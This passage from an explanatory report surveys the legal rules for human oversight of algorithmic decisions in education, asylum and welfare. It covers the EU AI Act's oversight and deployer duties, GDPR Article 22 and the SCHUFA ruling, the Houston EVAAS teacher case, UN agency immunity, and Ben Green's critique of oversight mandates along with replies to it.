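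This spares students accusations over coursework that nobody can check, but it makes supervised assessment more important. A three-hour exam can test whether a nursing student understands drug doses, but it is a poor substitute for a three-month research project. A supervisor who meets the student every fortnight to ask about the project will know far more about who is doing the work than a detector can estimate from the finished text.

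## Legal duties to keep a human in charge

Australian Catholic University used its own rules to stop staff accusing students on a detector's score alone. The European Union's 2024 AI Act will soon legally require many schools, asylum offices and benefits agencies to oversee their software. The Act's heaviest obligations apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some obligations fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

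### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the AI Act's oversight rule as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and these must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

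The article then lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

They must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. They can do this without following the model's calculations. A German asylum officer would understand the dialect software's limits fairly well if she had reliable error rates for each dialect. Monitoring is harder for someone who sees one case at a time. The Swiss placement officers had no way to notice from their screens that the pandemic had made GeoMatch's predictions unreliable.

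Human reviewers must remain aware of automation bias. An agency can train them on it, but such training only partly helped students in a flight simulator.

Reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly, which they can learn to do if the provider's information is right. For example, an officer can learn that "85% Gulf" does not mean an 85% chance that the applicant comes from the Gulf. But a Wisconsin counsellor who carefully followed the official guidance would still have misread a white pupil's score of 35.

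Reviewers must be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all. An agency can grant this power with one sentence in a staff manual, but whether it helps depends on what reviewers know about the case beyond the output, because overriding at random usually adds errors.

Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. This requirement makes most sense for a moving machine. A caseworker can ignore a score, but in most agencies only a manager could switch off the software that produces the scores.

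A reviewer could have all five abilities and still catch almost no errors. Article 14 does not specify how many errors she must find, how much time she must have or what independent evidence she must see. A court could interpret "effectively" more strictly and decide that nobody can effectively oversee a system whose outputs can't be checked. No court has had to rule on this because the duty does not apply yet.

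The EU AI Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in asylum, border control and law enforcement where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

### What the deployer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Neither article mentions time, and "support" is the closest term. An agency that allowed two minutes for a 20-minute check would struggle to show that it had provided enough support, though it could reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources.

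Some of the deployer's other duties may prevent more harm than the reviewer does. The deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, which the Home Office does not do for asylum applicants in Britain.

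The rule on records is less suitable for predictions. Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. Refugees' employment took three years to measure in Switzerland, and students' graduation took four or five in Wisconsin. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could not compare its predictions with what happened.

### Which uses count as high-risk

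*Annex III* of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In education, it covers systems that decide admission or assign people to institutions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating during tests. The asylum uses include helping authorities examine applications and judge the reliability of evidence. The list also covers systems used by or for public authorities to decide who can receive essential assistance and whether to reduce, stop or reclaim it. It also includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, or triage emergency patients.

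A provider can exempt a listed system if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares material for an assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating or predicting things about them from their data.

Providers cannot take an AI system out of the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In its discussion of lie detectors, the draft explains that a system can still influence a human's final decision through automation bias. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

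The table uses the list and the draft's examples to classify systems from earlier sections, assuming an EU authority runs each one. Several of the classifications are inferences.

| System | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Essay scoring that counts towards a grade | High-risk | It evaluates learning outcomes |
| AI-writing detector for take-home work | Not high-risk | The cheating category covers supervised tests |
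| Dropout score | Unclear | It depends on whether schools use it to choose a pupil's class or level |
| Dialect software for asylum claims | High-risk | It suggests an origin for officers to use in examining a claim |
| Neutral interview summary | Exempt | It is a preparatory task |
| Poverty score for emergency cash | High-risk | It determines who can receive assistance |
| Dutch student grant score | Probably not covered | People wrote all of its rules |
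| Refugee placement after protection | Probably not high-risk | It does not decide who gets protection or benefits |
| Damage map | Possibly high-risk | Emergency services might use it to set dispatch priorities |

Officials and investigators drew up the points for the Dutch score, DUO's, in a workshop, and the Act's preamble excludes systems whose rules come solely from people. A machine-learning model doing the same job would be high-risk, because the draft includes software that flags benefit claims for fraud investigation. A simple formula written by people can therefore fall outside Article 14 even if it is secret, although data protection law still applies to it.

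The draft excludes plagiarism checks on homework from the cheating category because they do not monitor students live. The same reasoning presumably excludes AI-writing detectors, so lecturers would have no duty under Article 14 to oversee a tool whose output they cannot check.

The exemption for summaries is also questionable. The draft exempts software that summarises medical reports for benefit decisions, partly because the case handler must still review the relevant information in the reports. But people buy such software largely to reduce reading. An asylum summary loses its exemption if the system adds things the applicant did not say or assesses her credibility. The draft does not list omissions as grounds for losing the exemption, though they are the errors a caseworker is least likely to notice.

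These duties may not apply to charities. The public-assistance category covers only public authorities and organisations acting on their behalf, so a charity distributing its own money could use the same poverty score as a ministry without having to meet the high-risk requirements.

### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national regulators.

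Under the EU's AI Act, providers who follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, so providers still had none for human oversight.

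The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it. The separate duty to assign competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems remains.

The European Union also extended to deployers a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This change may help more, because an agency with this legal basis might be able to compare people by origin itself, whereas DUO had to ask the national statistics office to make such a comparison of students.

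### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law with suitable safeguards permits, or to which the person explicitly consents. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

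The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add an employee who approves everything. But under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not get a proper explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA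 had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

The same logic seems to apply when a company sells poverty scores to a benefits office that nearly always follows them. It is less clear how the ruling applies when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision.

The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and the share of decisions that match the score would not show whether staff relied on it. Suppose an office rejects 96 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may have read the files and reached the same view. To test this, the office could give two groups of caseworkers the same 100 closed files from low-scoring applicants, showing one group the real scores and the other falsely high ones. If the group shown false scores rejects 40 applicants instead of 96, staff are relying mainly on the score, but if it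 rejects 94, they are relying mainly on the files.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company might satisfy this by saying how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must see the disputed information and weigh both sides' interests.

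A family could use such an explanation to spot a wrong input, such as a car it had sold, but not to tell whether a correctly calculated score measured its poverty well.

### The Houston teachers who could not check their scores

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. People who challenge a public body's algorithm can instead invoke the Fourteenth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law.

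Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, software made by SAS. It estimates a teacher's contribution to test results by comparing pupils' actual progress with their predicted progress. The district used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its equations and code secret, the district did not check the scores, and an expert working for the teachers could not reproduce them.

In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' union and several teachers to pursue a claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. He observed that a data-entry mistake or coding error could produce a wrong score, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. Even a known mistake was hard to fix, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change other teachers' scores.

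The judge rejected a separate claim that the ratings were too irrational to use at all. He also accepted that SAS could keep its algorithm secret, but wrote that if this secrecy made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The case settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers could not verify them. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a public employer can lose the use of a score because the supplier keeps its workings secret, even if no one proves the score wrong.

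The claim concerned the teacher's ability to check the score, whereas Article 14 concerns the overseer's. Access to the equations might have exposed a miscalculation, but it would not have shown whether a correctly calculated score measured good teaching. A head teacher who had watched the lessons would have had better evidence on that question.

The protection also depends on what the government takes away. The teachers had a legally protected interest in their jobs, as people already receiving welfare do in their benefits. A Wisconsin pupil with a red label would find it much harder to identify any property or liberty that the state had taken from her.

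### Aid agencies beyond the reach of courts

A refugee may have no court to turn to if a UN agency refuses them food. A 1946 convention makes the United Nations immune from legal process unless it waives its immunity, and a 1947 convention gives similar protection to specialised agencies. Regulators therefore generally cannot enforce the GDPR or the AI Act against these bodies. Ordinary charities based in the EU have no such immunity and must follow data protection law.

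UN agencies rely largely on their own policies. The *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System*, adopted in 2022, require that people be able to decide when to use an AI system and to override it. As a rule, agencies must not leave life-and-death decisions, or other decisions affecting fundamental rights, to AI. If AI informs a decision about someone's rights or benefits, the agency should tell that person and give them access to the reasons.

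These are strong promises, and the last would have helped the woman in the Togo example who could not find out why she had received no money. But no outside regulator can fine an agency for breaking them. They also do not specify how much time a reviewer needs or what evidence the reviewer should have.

In surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, 93% of the aid workers who responded in 2025 and 95% in January 2026 used AI, but under a quarter said their organisation had a formal policy on it. People interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, but it still seems that many staff must decide for themselves how carefully to check its output.

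One proposal is to let people contest the information an agency's system holds or produces about them. The Signal Code, which researchers at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative published in 2017, includes a right to correct false information and seek redress for harm. An agency could put this into practice by telling families which facts counted against them and giving a local office the power and money to reverse a decision.

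Communities could also challenge patterns that no single family can see, such as a list that leaves out nearly everyone in one hamlet. Village meetings in Bangladesh were worse than phone scores at finding the poorest households, so communities should probably not replace the model. But neighbours can still correct an out-of-date survey. The agency would need to investigate such claims itself, because influential families could otherwise use the process to get their relatives onto the list.

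### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement, for example by people who understand the algorithm and can override it.

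Green argues that experiments on people checking AI advice do not support policies that require a human to stay in charge. That evidence applies more strongly to a dropout prediction than to an essay mark, which a teacher can check by reading the essay.

Green's second objection, a political one, is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify. If the algorithm then fails, the front-line worker may take the blame, which is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The Home Office offered this kind of reassurance when it told critics of its summaries that people make the decisions.

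Green proposes a two-stage process that puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case through a democratic process.

Gathering the evidence need not take very much staff time. Suppose 20 caseworkers each review 50 closed files, including five in which specialists have confirmed an error. At 20 minutes a file, the test takes about 333 hours. If staff catch 50 of the 100 wrong outputs and overturn 18 of the 900 right ones, the 95% intervals are about 40% to 60% and 1.3% to 3.1%. Even at the unfavourable ends of both intervals, staff overturn wrong outputs at nearly 13 times the rate at which they overturn right ones. By the first section's arithmetic, this ratio must be above nine when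 10% of outputs are wrong, so this review would pass.

Caseworkers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so a failure would be more informative than a pass. Predictions also require old cases with known outcomes, and a review that worked on those might fail after a pandemic, so agencies would need to repeat the test.

### Replies to Green

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that American law should give individuals a right to dispute significant automated decisions about them. A sample check like Togo's phone survey cannot replace that right, because it does not identify the people who were wrongly rejected.

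Green's evidence is also a weaker argument against human review that serves purposes other than accuracy. Swiss officers, for example, could keep a patient near a clinic even if they could not judge job prospects. An agency that removed such staff after they failed an accuracy test might lose such benefits, which the test did not measure.

Gaube and colleagues want to combine individual review with institutional checks. They share Green's concern about giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and they accept that human oversight cannot address every risk. Besides people who correct single outputs and analysts who monitor the whole system, they propose compliance staff who enforce laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer, for example, could respond to patients' reports by ordering that a model be retrained.

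Johann Laux, one of Gaube's co-authors, suggests in separate work that lawmakers should build distrust of overseers into the rules. His principles include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having several people decide together. These measures could restrain a biased or careless reviewer, though group decisions take more time and may not help if everyone relies on the same score.

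The combined approach answers Green's objection only if agencies also test the extra layers. If a compliance officer confirms that every caseworker attended a course on automation bias, this may help an agency document its compliance with Article 14 without preventing any mistakes.
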